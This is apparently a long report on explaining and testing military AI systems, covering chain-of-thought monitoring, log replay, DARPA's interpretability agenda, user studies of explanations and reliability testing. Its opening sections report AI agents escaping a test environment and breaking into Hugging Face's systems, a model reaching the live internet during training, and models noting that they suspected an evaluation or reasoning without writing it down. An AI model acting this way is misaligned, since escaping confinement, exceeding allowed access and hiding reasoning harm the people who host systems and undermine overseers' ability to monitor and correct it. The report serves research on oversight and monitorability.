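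Other evidence is more favourable. Exame mentions tests presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in which the chain of thought helped monitors find problems they missed when they saw only the actions. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, a monitor tuned to catch as much as possible missed almost nothing when it had the full record. A reviewer could therefore use the chain of thought to find things to check in the log, but should not clear an action because the reasoning seems harmless.

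Monitoring a model's chain of thought will probably become less useful. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that models that predict text better or have certain newer architectures can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI regards unwritten reasoning ability and chain-of-thought control as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

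Astra uses one of these newer architectures, a looped transformer, which passes its internal activity through the same layers several times. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that advances in capability must not make models less scrutable. Armed forces have a practical reason to agree, because a supplier's upgrade could make a model's reasoning unreadable after they had come to rely on reading it.

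### Reconstructing causes from logs

Investigators can also study an agent without access to its internals if they have a full log, which should include every document the agent read, every search and tool call, every note and the model version. They can then restore the agent to an earlier step, change one thing and run it again.

For the invented agent, investigators would put the word "possible" back into the notes at step 12. Because an agent may act differently each time, they would run both versions many times. If the agent recommended the vehicle in 90 of 100 runs with "launcher" but only 10 of 100 with "possible launcher", the missing word would almost certainly have been a major cause. The investigators still would not know why the model dropped it, but the unit could require agents to quote patrol reports word for word.

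Finding step 12 is harder, because many things could be changed in each of the 60 steps and some failures occur only when two small errors combine. A reviewer model can suggest where to look, but it may miss the same things as the agent. Replaying also requires recorded responses from every tool, and an agent that takes a new path may request a satellite image that nobody recorded.

Business Today gives an example of automated review detecting a problem. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert at a point in the recording about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is weak evidence that the system would detect a new kind of incident, because OpenAI expanded it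 after this one.

In September, a model reached the live internet during training. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is better evidence, since the incident was not a replay. But the monitoring system also uses activation probes and the model's written reasoning, so neither example shows what OpenAI could have detected from logs of actions alone. Both examples also show only how quickly OpenAI noticed a problem, and finding the cause may take much longer.

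### What AI Forge asks researchers to solve

DARPA and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) run AI Forge, which had no active projects in late August, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. The AI Forge research agenda sets out five challenges in interpretability and draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies.

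The first is to develop causal methods that can predict failure. DARPA complains that many current methods show only that a feature mattered, and it wants to know which mechanism causes a decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress. The spider experiment identified the mechanism that caused a decision, but only for a very short prompt with a known answer. It does not show when an agent that reads hundreds of intelligence reports will fail.

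The second challenge is to find the causes of failures that emerge over long interactions, without access to the model's internals. DARPA notes that a small earlier event or a gradual drift in behaviour may cause such a failure. It wants tools that continuously monitor a deployed system and keep records that others can verify. Replaying a log is a start, but it becomes harder with every additional step.

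The third challenge is to automate explanation, because experts cannot analyse every model and mission by hand. DARPA wants explanations suited to different users and to text, images, audio and other sensor data. It warns that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust a system too much, so the explanations need continual checking. If another model checks them, that model needs testing too. The British result suggests that a monitor can do worse when it has more text to read.

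The fourth challenge is auditing how an agent sets goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory. DARPA suggests looking for behavioural "fingerprints" of common failures, and wants tools that turn an alarm into a testable hypothesis about the cause. For the invented agent, a useful hypothesis would be that it drops expressions of doubt whenever it summarises a patrol report. Testers could check this on other reports without rerunning the whole mission.

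The fifth challenge, judging AI-made science, is more about checking results than explaining models. If a computer can verify a mathematical proof, nobody needs to know how the model found it. An AI-designed experiment in biology is harder to judge, because confirmation may take months and experts may disagree. DARPA wants evidence reviewers can trace and reproduce, and ways to test any AI system used as a judge.

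The report's other two research areas are adversarial robustness and AI control, which covers keeping systems within authorised limits.

NSF says the partners will revisit the challenges every six months, and a second list already exists. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges, down from 15, and only two, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability", are under interpretability. Judging AI-made science now falls under a new area, AI Assurance. Automated explanation and agent auditing no longer have their own headings, although researchers could work on either under the two remaining interpretability challenges.

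The new guiding question for interpretability is whether people can detect failures early enough to act, find the cause and correct it. This aim is more practical and easier to test than making a model understandable in general. A team could plant faults in an agent and measure how many a method finds, and how soon. However, researchers may pay less attention to the operator, who needs an explanation even when nothing has failed.

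### What operators, testers and investigators can use

Operators are furthest from having what they need. A chain of thought is readable, but an operator with a minute to decide cannot compare it with a 60-step log. A probe might provide a quick warning, but it would not indicate whether to doubt the patrol report, the satellite image or the agent's notes. For now, showing the original source beside each claim would be more useful. An analyst who saw "possible launcher" in the source and "launcher" in the agent's claim would notice the error without learning anything about the model.

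Testers are much closer to having the explanations they need, because they have time and can run experiments. They can use the chain of thought or the Jacobian lens to form a hypothesis about a weakness, then change the agent's inputs or internal activity to test it. They may also learn whether an agent's good behaviour depends on signs that the scenario is artificial. In a November study by OpenAI that Exame describes, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the range was 4.6 to 23.5 per cent. But testers cannot tell from these methods how many weaknesses remain, and results for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

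An investigator can already use a complete log to establish what the agent read, when an error entered its notes and who approved the recommendation. Replays may identify the input or step that caused the error, which is often enough to prevent a repeat. They will not show what in the training made the model drop a word like "possible", or where else it might do so. Investigating that would require the training records and the exact version of the model, and the supplier may have replaced that version by the time the inquiry begins.

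## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who reads it. Whether researchers count it as a success depends on what they measure. Some ask people whether they like the explanation or trust the system more because of it. Others test understanding, often by having people predict what the system will do next. Fewer test performance, which is how well people do their task with the system's help. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, which covers 100 user studies, cites a scheme that separates satisfaction, mental models (people's ideas of how a system works) and performance.

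An explanation can improve some of these results without improving the others. An analyst might like the launcher detector's heat maps, trust the detector more because of them and predict its scores well, yet still mistake just as many lorries for launchers as before.

A military needs calibrated reliance, which means that people rely on a system neither too much nor too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an analyst reports a lorry because a detector wrongly marked one. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

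The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people trust their own judgement over a machine's output, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. For example, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

### Counting errors in 100 alerts

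Suppose the launcher detector sends the analyst 100 alerts, of which 90 are right. If she accepts them all, she makes 10 errors. Now each alert comes with an explanation, which leads her to reject w of the wrong alerts and r of the right ones:

errors = (10 − w) + r

| | Wrong alerts rejected | Right alerts rejected | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Explanation A | 6 | 5 | 9 |
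| Explanation B | 6 | 12 | 16 |

With explanation B, she rejects 60 per cent of the wrong alerts and 13 per cent of the right ones. She would have made fewer errors by accepting every alert, because right alerts outnumber wrong ones nine to one. The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for an explanation to reduce errors.

The same explanation could be valuable where the alerts are less accurate. If the drone moved to woodland and only 50 of the next 100 alerts were right, the same rejection rates would leave her with about 27 errors instead of 50.

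Errors rarely do equal harm, although the comparison so far has counted them equally. Accepting a wrong alert may put a lorry driver on a target list, while rejecting a right one may leave a launcher free to fire. Explanation B reduces the number of wrong alerts the analyst accepts from 10 to 4 but causes her to reject 12 right ones. This reduces the total harm if accepting a wrong alert is more than twice as harmful as rejecting a right one, even though the number of errors rises from 10 to 16. Explanation A reduces the number of errors, but if missing a launcher is more than 1.2 times as harmful as a false report, the analyst would do better to accept every alert. If an experiment reports only accuracy, a commander therefore cannot use it to decide whether to adopt an explanation.

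### DARPA's programme, 2017 to 2021

DARPA planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it for four years from 2017. According to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), the programme aimed to enable users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Gunning briefed potential bidders in August 2016 on the programme's two problem areas, data analysis and autonomy.

The programme's three challenges were to make models more explainable, design good interfaces for the explanations, and understand the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha write that the developer teams took on the first two, and Gunning's plan had made the psychology a separate area of work. The teams included Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon and Rutgers universities and the University of California, Berkeley. Their subjects ranged from game-playing agents to chest X-rays and poisoned classifiers, so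 the programme was not a single experiment on one kind of explanation.

Turek said in a 2021 briefing that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 did the experiments alone, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

Turek reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that gave only the decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for people to need the help. An analyst who can plainly see a launcher, for example, gains nothing from a heat map of it. Explanations were also particularly valuable in unusual cases and helped more when the AI was wrong. This last finding fits the arithmetic above, since an explanation can prevent errors of commission only if there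 are wrong outputs to catch.

The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people perform worse. This is a problem for military designers because operators often have the least attention to spare in the hard cases where an explanation might help. Turek adds that measures can change over time, so a result from someone's first hour with a system may not hold after a month.

Berkeley's team reversed the usual arrangement and let people advise the system. Users gave a self-driving car model rules in ordinary language, which supplied knowledge it had missed. Turek reports that this improved safety, and that letting users give advice raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone did. Similarly, an analyst might tell the launcher detector to disregard churned earth during the ploughing season. If she then saw it make fewer mistakes, that would be a better reason to trust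 it than a pleasing explanation.

The briefing lists these findings without effect sizes or the number of experiments supporting each one. Another limitation is that about 85 per cent of participants were unsupervised. Researchers cannot see whether someone working alone online reads an explanation or clicks past it to finish sooner, so a useful explanation may look useless. Most people recruited this way also know little about reading drone images or planning patrols, and their bad choices have no consequences. An experienced analyst might need less help, or might spot a bad explanation that these participants would accept.

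Supervision ensures that participants pay attention, but it does not make students representative of soldiers, and Turek does not say how many participants were service members. The finding about mental effort probably carries over best to military use, since people are unlikely to have more attention to spare in combat than in a quiet room. It is much less certain how much explanations would improve a trained operator's decisions.

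### Four explanations and no clear winner

In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe a series of Oregon State experiments that all used strategy games. In the first, 124 people watched an agent control a tank that had to choose which of four areas to attack. One group got no explanation. Another saw heat maps of what the agent was attending to, a third saw bars that split its expected reward into parts, and a fourth saw both.

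Over a two-hour session, participants tried to predict each of 14 decisions by the agent before seeing it, and at the end they wrote down how they thought the agent worked. Only those who had both explanations, the reward bars and the heat maps, described the agent significantly better than those who had none. The reward bars helped participants predict the agent's next move more than the heat maps did. But every group's results varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group showed any sign of improving with practice.

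The researchers suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of an agent that lacked one of its own world. They therefore built an agent that played a version of StarCraft and predicted the results of its possible actions several moves ahead, and they displayed these predictions as a branching tree. In a study of 22 students, 11 saw this tree and 11 saw a display for an agent that did not look ahead. The first group made 48 comments on the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the second. This suggests that the tree gave people more information they could use to interpret the agent's reasoning, but the study was small and more comments need not mean better decisions.

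Watching these students, the researchers noticed that people were struggling to invent a method for studying the agent while they were also trying to understand it. They found a method in the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the mid-1970s to help units learn from exercises. Their version, after-action review for AI, has seven steps:

1. A facilitator describes the setting.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
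3. At each decision under review, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen.
4. An assessor describes what actually happened.
5. The assessor explains why it happened.
6. The assessor writes down what the decision taught them.
7. After the last decision, the assessor draws general lessons from all of them.

The assessor also has to predict the agent's action before seeing the action or its explanation. The researchers wanted people to think about what the right action was instead of going along with whatever the agent did.

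They then asked experienced players with no background in AI to find 10 flaws in the agent's reasoning. Everyone had the same explanations, but only some used the review procedure. Those who used it filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 for the rest. They found significantly more of the 10 flaws, and a significantly larger share of their reports described real flaws. The larger share matters because simply filing more reports would not have made them right more often.

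This is among the better evidence that explanations can be useful, but the study tested the procedure. Both groups had explanations, so the comparison doesn't show how well people would have done with the review alone. The researchers also didn't test the prediction step separately from the others. The method suits some military users much better than others. A test team could stop a recording of a surveillance drone's flight every few minutes, write down what the drone should do next and compare that with what it did, but an operator with one minute to decide wouldn't have time for this.

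### A popular explanation that misled people

In *Loss in Value*, a 2025 study, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues found that people liked an explanation that sometimes made them perform worse. The 69 participants, none with a background in AI, watched an agent play a larger version of noughts and crosses and tried to predict 17 of its moves. Of the participants, 34 saw the original explanations and 35 saw a revised set, which included a list of the agent's top five options for the move it had just made.

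Experiments of this type usually mark each prediction right or wrong, which treats a near miss like a wild guess. Hamid and colleagues instead measured how much worse the predicted move was in the agent's own estimation:

prediction error = | agent's score for its own move − agent's score for the predicted move |

The agent scored each move as its estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing. A participant's error was the difference between the scores of the agent's chosen move and the move the participant predicted, so predicting a move scored at 38 when the agent's was scored at 40 gave an error of 2. Marking predictions as simply right or wrong showed a noticeable difference between the two groups on only one of the 17 moves, while measuring the error showed differences on six.

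The list of five moves accounted for these differences. More than a third of the people who had it said it was useful. On three of the six moves, the game continued much as before, and the old list was a good guide to what the agent would do next. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game, and people who had seen the list picked an outdated option from it significantly more often than people who had never seen it.

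The launcher detector could cause the same problem, although targeting is very different from noughts and crosses. A panel showing which cues drove the detector's recent alerts would help the analyst while the drone stayed over open country, but once the drone reached the wood, the panel could encourage her to rely on cues that no longer worked. A satisfaction survey would not reveal this, and averaging results over the whole flight might hide it.

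The explanations also worked better for some people than for others. Hamid and colleagues grouped participants by how they approach problems, such as how willing they were to take risks with technology. On one move, the revised explanations disadvantaged cautious, methodical people but not the others. A military that tested a display only on enthusiastic volunteers could miss this difference.

### How few methods researchers test on people

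Most explanation methods have not been tested with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate a method, and 128 of those reported a study with human participants. That is 0.7 per cent of the total, while Suh had expected 30 or 40 per cent. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, gives the number of papers with such studies as 126.

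A search for particular terms will miss some studies. The laboratory says that of about 1,000 papers that never mentioned people, fewer than a dozen provided any validation for their claims. If those papers were typical of the roughly 18,000 that the search set aside, it missed at most about 200 studies, and the true share is still below 2 per cent. Not every paper needs a user study, since some methods are meant only to help engineers find bugs. But a supplier that offers an explanation tool to analysts is making a claim about people, and publishing the tool's method is no evidence for that claim.

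### Who follows wrong advice?

Studies of overreliance often give people advice that is sometimes wrong, without explaining it. Horowitz and Kahn did this in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge tend to be overconfident. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university.

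Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

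In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, compared with 9 per cent for the public. For only the trials with wrong advice, a statistical model estimates the rates at about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. Cadets had also done much better during practice, with 77 per cent of their answers correct. The public managed 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing, and it is reasonable for someone who is guessing to take advice. The difference in switching remained when the researchers allowed for practice scores, but the surveys were three years apart, so they cannot show that West Point's training caused it.

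Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent may be too high, because it may include people who kept their answer when it already matched the advice. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But with 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be only about 524 trials with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer. The paper counts 516. The researchers also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

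Nobody in this experiment received an explanation, but the description of the source affected the cadets. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the source was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. Whether the source was a human or an AI made no significant difference. Among the young, university-educated public, the description had no significant effect. For these cadets, then, one sentence about testing had some of the effect that people expect explanations to have, although it would have had the same effect if it had been false.

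Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen the launcher detector succeed 50 times in a row has little reason to study the explanation of the next alert. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, in which the most effective designs made people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Simplistic or overly demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

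It is also hard for a person and a machine together to beat the better of the two. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in which such combinations did worse than the best human or AI working alone. The same happens with explanation B in the example above, where the analyst and the detector together make 16 errors and the detector alone makes 10.

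### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The most relevant experiments for targeting used military personnel and varied how much they were told. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real decision support system for targeting and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

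According to Shereshevsky, adding more detailed information removed the difference between the human and the machine. The paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, is more cautious. It reports that explanation features reduced algorithm aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. A reader commenting on Schneier's post describes the added information as three points of source data. If that is correct, the explanation showed people the evidence for the target, which is what commanders and lawyers mostly need, and did not describe how the model worked.

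But a smaller gap between how often people approve the officers' targets and the machine's doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. If the machine's targets are as sound as the officers', people should approve both equally often. If they are worse, people were right to be wary, and an explanation that removes their caution does harm. The published summaries describe how willing people were to approve strikes, but not how often they were right to. In the launcher example, this would be like knowing how many alerts the analyst accepted but not which of them were launchers.

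The absence of automation bias also seems to conflict with press reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved Lavender's suggestions within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong, and that the practice reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. Even if the reports were right, the experiment's finding could also be true. An experiment cannot easily reproduce weeks of fatigue or pressure to approve more targets, and staff who are instructed to accept the machine's output can act the same way as staff who are biased towards it. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

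### What Australian researchers and American officers add

Australian defence research has produced a more favourable result, though it is reported in less detail. Researchers funded by the country's Defence Science and Technology Group designed a way to explain an AI planner's decisions to military commanders. According to the University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions*, people who received the explanations allocated resources better, and trusted the planner more, than people who received none. The study made the right comparison and measured performance, but the university gives no figures and describes the participants only as "people", so it is unclear whether any were commanders. A further three-year project was to study explanation for intelligence analysts in complex maritime scenarios.

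Explanations cannot help someone who ignores the system. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments in which participants chose whether to use lethal force in realistic simulations. The experiments suggested that people may give an AI tool's data no weight, although most researchers assume they will give it some. An opinion survey could easily have missed this.

Lushenko's own work is a survey of that type, and its strength is that the respondents were officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In October 2023 he asked them to rate their trust in hypothetical AI systems that differed in nine respects. An earlier account from Brookings, apparently of the same survey, reports nearly 100 usable responses and more than 800 ratings, and says that the sample does not represent the US military as a whole. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.59 for moderately precise systems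 and 0.70 for the most precise. Officers also trusted a system more if its purpose was not lethal, if people kept some control over it and if international rules governed it.

Lushenko measured what officers said about imaginary systems, and the trust they reported may not predict what they would do with a real one. He also did not include explanation among the nine features, so his results cannot show whether officers would accept less precision in exchange for a system that explained its outputs.

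## Is thorough testing enough without explanation?

If tests show that a military system works, its users may not need to know how it works. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood comes close to this position in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), arguing that explanations matter much less to the people who use a weapon than to those who build and repair it.

### Wood's case against relying on explanation

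Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the signals of a radar or jammer, and the guns that defend ships against missiles identify targets mainly by their speed and heading. Soldiers need training that teaches them when such a weapon will work and when it won't. Knowing why might help them learn faster, but they don't have to be able to design or repair the weapon.

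Wood expects much of the AI in other current and near-future weapons to be simple enough to understand directly, and some to be opaque but used where a mistake about the target is unlikely. His example is DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI pilots reliably outperformed human ones in several respects. Nobody could fully explain the software's choices, but a fighter jet in a dogfight has little opportunity to attack the wrong target.

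The harder cases are opaque systems that choose targets in more complicated surroundings. If nobody supervises the weapon during its mission, an explanation has no reader. Engineers could list in advance the factors that might affect its decisions, but a complete list would be too long to use and a short one might omit the factor that mattered. If a person supervises the weapon, a detailed explanation may take too long to read and a brief one may mislead. Wood borrows an example from Cynthia Rudin, in which software produced two heat maps for one photograph of a dog. The maps looked much the same, although one showed the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute.

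Explanations could also make commanders careless, because they might assume that anyone who can read the explanations can operate the weapon, or that staff trained on one system can switch to another. Wood fears that explainability could become a "check box", and that an army could then field a weapon that nobody really knows how to handle.

Wood would rather pair each system with a dedicated handler, as armies do with combat dogs. A handler cannot see into the dog's mind, but after long training with it, he knows when it will obey and when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist might be better at explaining the dog's behavior but worse at predicting it. Wood can distinguish six ways his own dog sniffs, but he doubts that a written description of them would help a stranger much.

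Wood assumes that armed forces act in good faith, look hard for faults, and set their weapons to hold fire in doubtful cases, even if that means missing more real targets. He leaves out weapons that go on learning in the field. Even Wood does not think that testing alone is enough. He also wants handlers who know the machine, and he makes a large exception for engineers, designers and troubleshooters, to whom explanations are "almost certain to be beneficial".

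The comparison with dogs is weakest when software changes. A dog changes slowly and in front of its handler, but a supplier could replace the launcher detector's network overnight, leaving the analyst with months of experience of a model no longer in use. A fault in a network is also present in every copy, whereas a dog's bad habit is limited to that dog.

The Patriot missile system that shot down the British Tornado is also a problem for Wood's argument. It followed written rules, like the weapons for which he thinks explanation is irrelevant. Yet a crew who knew how broad its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were would have had a reason to doubt that the Tornado was one. Wood could fairly reply that this is knowledge of when the weapon fails, which good training should provide.

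His own historical example is the USS Vincennes' downing of an airliner, which he blames on a poor interface and overconfidence in the ship's combat system. Kahn and colleagues use the same case as an example of algorithm aversion. The two accounts contradict each other about whether the crew trusted the system too much or too little. In both, however, the problem was how people worked with the system, and an explanation of its inner workings would probably not have helped.

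### Drugs, antibiotics and colleagues

People rely on many other things they can't explain. Holm (2019), in *In Defense of the Black Box*, asks what use an answer is if we don't know why it is the answer. Judging by medicine, it can be very useful. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials show that it works, although nobody fully understands how. Most patients would prefer a drug with good trial results to one with only a good theory behind it.

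This reasoning holds as long as the patients resemble the people in the trials. Human biology changes very little between the trial and the prescription. Bacteria, however, evolve resistance to antibiotics, so laboratories have to keep checking whether an old antibiotic still works. A military system is more like an antibiotic than like lithium, because an enemy can deliberately adapt to it.

Commanders also trust officers whose brains they cannot inspect. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, discusses this comparison between officers and AI in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). He accepts that people make mistakes, and more of them as war speeds up, but says that others can understand a person's error and learn from it, which may be impossible with AI. He is only partly right, because an officer can answer questions but her account may be a reconstruction.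 Investigators with a saved model and a complete log can also rerun an AI's decision a hundred times with one fact changed, which they cannot do with an officer.

A better reason to treat colleagues differently is that people have spent their lives predicting other people. *Trustworthy Autonomy*, by Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon on testing, describes common sense as a set of mental models of how humans behave. It warns that these models may be wrong for a machine. A commander can guess how a sensible lieutenant would treat a lorry carrying pipes, even if neither has seen one before, but she has no such basis for guessing what the launcher detector would do.

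### How many trials does it take?

Suppose testers want to show that a system succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time. They run n independent trials and accept the system only if it never fails. If its true reliability is r, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is rⁿ. The testers want a system that only just falls short of the standard to have no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing, which is what 95 per cent confidence means here:

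rⁿ ≤ 0.05

n × ln(r) ≤ ln(0.05)

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(r)

The inequality reverses in the last line because ln(r) is negative. For 99 per cent, the calculation is −2.9957 / −0.01005, or about 298.1, so the testers need 299 trials.

| Reliability to be shown | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

Raising the reliability to be shown from 99 to 99.9 per cent, or from 99.9 to 99.99, takes about ten times as many trials. If the testers decide beforehand to allow one failure, they need 473 trials to show 99 per cent reliability, compared with 299 with none allowed.

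Whether this much testing is practical depends on the system. Running a classifier on 2,995 labelled images takes very little time once someone has collected them. For an aircraft that makes one test flight a day, 299 flights would take about ten months, and 2,995 flights would take more than eight years. Simulation is faster, but then somebody has to show that the simulator is realistic enough. The trials must also be independent, so 299 frames of the same lorry from one flight do not count as 299 trials.

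Even 99 per cent reliability may be too low. If software had proposed all of the roughly 1,000 targets that US forces hit on the first day of strikes against Iran, and been right 99 per cent of the time, about ten would have been wrong. A fault that occurs on average once in 1,000 uses also has a 74 per cent chance of not appearing in 299 trials (0.999²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.74).

### When the test no longer resembles the mission

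The calculation only works if the trials are a fair sample of the conditions in which the system will operate. The r in the formula is an average over those conditions. Suppose the launcher detector labels 99.9 per cent of vehicles correctly in open country but only 60 per cent in woodland, and that 1 per cent of the test images show woodland:

0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.60 ≈ 0.995

The detector meets the 99 per cent standard. The drone then moves to an area where half the images show woodland:

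0.50 × 0.999 + 0.50 × 0.60 ≈ 0.80

The detector is the same, but it now gets one vehicle in five wrong. The original result was correct for the original mixture of images, but it doesn't guarantee the same accuracy after a distribution shift, when that mixture changes. Repeating the test with the original mixture would never have revealed the problem.

A change of language can cause the same problem. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that large general-purpose models are markedly less accurate in some non-English languages, especially Arabic, and says that Israeli forces have nevertheless used them to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza. Users could have learned little about this weakness from good scores in English.

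Testers could examine woodland separately if they thought of it, but each added factor multiplies the number of combinations to test. Four types of terrain, three kinds of weather, three camera angles and two seasons make 72 combinations. Showing 99 per cent reliability in each would take 21,528 trials without a failure.

Aircraft testers avoid this kind of problem because they understand aerodynamics. Porter and colleagues explain that testers can fly an aircraft near the limits of its safe speeds and heights and infer that it is safe in between. With a black box, testers cannot be sure that the factors they vary are the ones that affect its decisions. The less they understand a system, the less they can infer from each result and the more data they need. Nobody needs trials to establish that a pressure mine cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. A sentry robot that shoots approaching enemies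 has a similar task, but its testers would have to find out how it recognises an enemy.

An explanation of the whole model could reduce the testing needed here. If testers could use it to establish that the season has no effect on the detector, the 72 combinations would fall to 36 and the trials to 10,764.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines predictability and understandability in AI. It starts from the idea that AI should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. In its example, a drone maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone is highly reliable and technically predictable, its operators can't know exactly what it will do, because they don't know what is in the tunnels. Holland Michel calls this operational unpredictability.

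Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels. In his view, it is enough to predict what the drone will do in each situation it might meet. This is a good answer for the tunnel drone, but it assumes that people describe situations by the features the machine responds to. If the launcher detector responds to churned earth and nobody knows this, the description "a lorry beside a wood" omits the feature that determines the result, and the handler may predict correctly for months and then be wrong without warning.

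UNIDIR (2021) goes further in its summary of a later report, which says autonomous systems will fail in ways that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Boothby, in the Lieber Institute article, says testers must have a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system perform badly, from sycophancy to hacking, and must test for all of them. Nobody can write a complete list if UNIDIR is right that some failures are impossible to anticipate.

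Enemies make the sampling problem worse because they do not choose conditions at random. If they learn how to trigger a fault that appears once in 1,000 trials, it may appear every time. Porter and colleagues propose measuring how quickly enemies can find new ways to exploit a system and how quickly its owners can respond. This form of testing has to continue for as long as the system is in service.

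Armed forces could test a system in realistic conditions without taking the full risk, much as hospitals let junior doctors do the safest procedures first, under supervision. An army could use software that detects launchers to flag vehicles, while the software also recorded, without acting on it, which ones it would have attacked. This would test the software in the actual area of operations, but it would not help in the first week of a war somewhere new.

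### Responsibility and reasons

Some people object to unexplained weapons even when they are reliable. The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, the British advocacy group Article 36, named after the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons, proposes a legal duty of explicability for autonomy in weapons. The group argues that the duty would rule out some kinds of system, give reviewers something to examine during development, and make it easier to hold people accountable for using the systems still allowed.

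In the Lieber Institute article, Boothby raises the most serious form of this worry, that a system might give acceptable answers in tests for the wrong reasons, then apply the same reasoning in an operation with disastrous results. He expects governments to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and set thresholds for each use. A decision to use nuclear weapons might need a trustworthiness score of ten out of ten, and other uses of force a high score. Commanders could then assume that a system their state had issued was lawful within its stated limits. Boothby does not conclude that every unexplained system is unlawful.

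This would put most of the burden on the reviewer, who has months, and little on the commander. The commander must still be able to say why she relied on the detector, but she can do that without knowing how it works. "It was right in all of 2,995 tests in terrain like this, and a second drone confirmed the vehicle" would be a good reason. If she had sent the detector into untested woodland, an elaborate heat map would not justify her decision.

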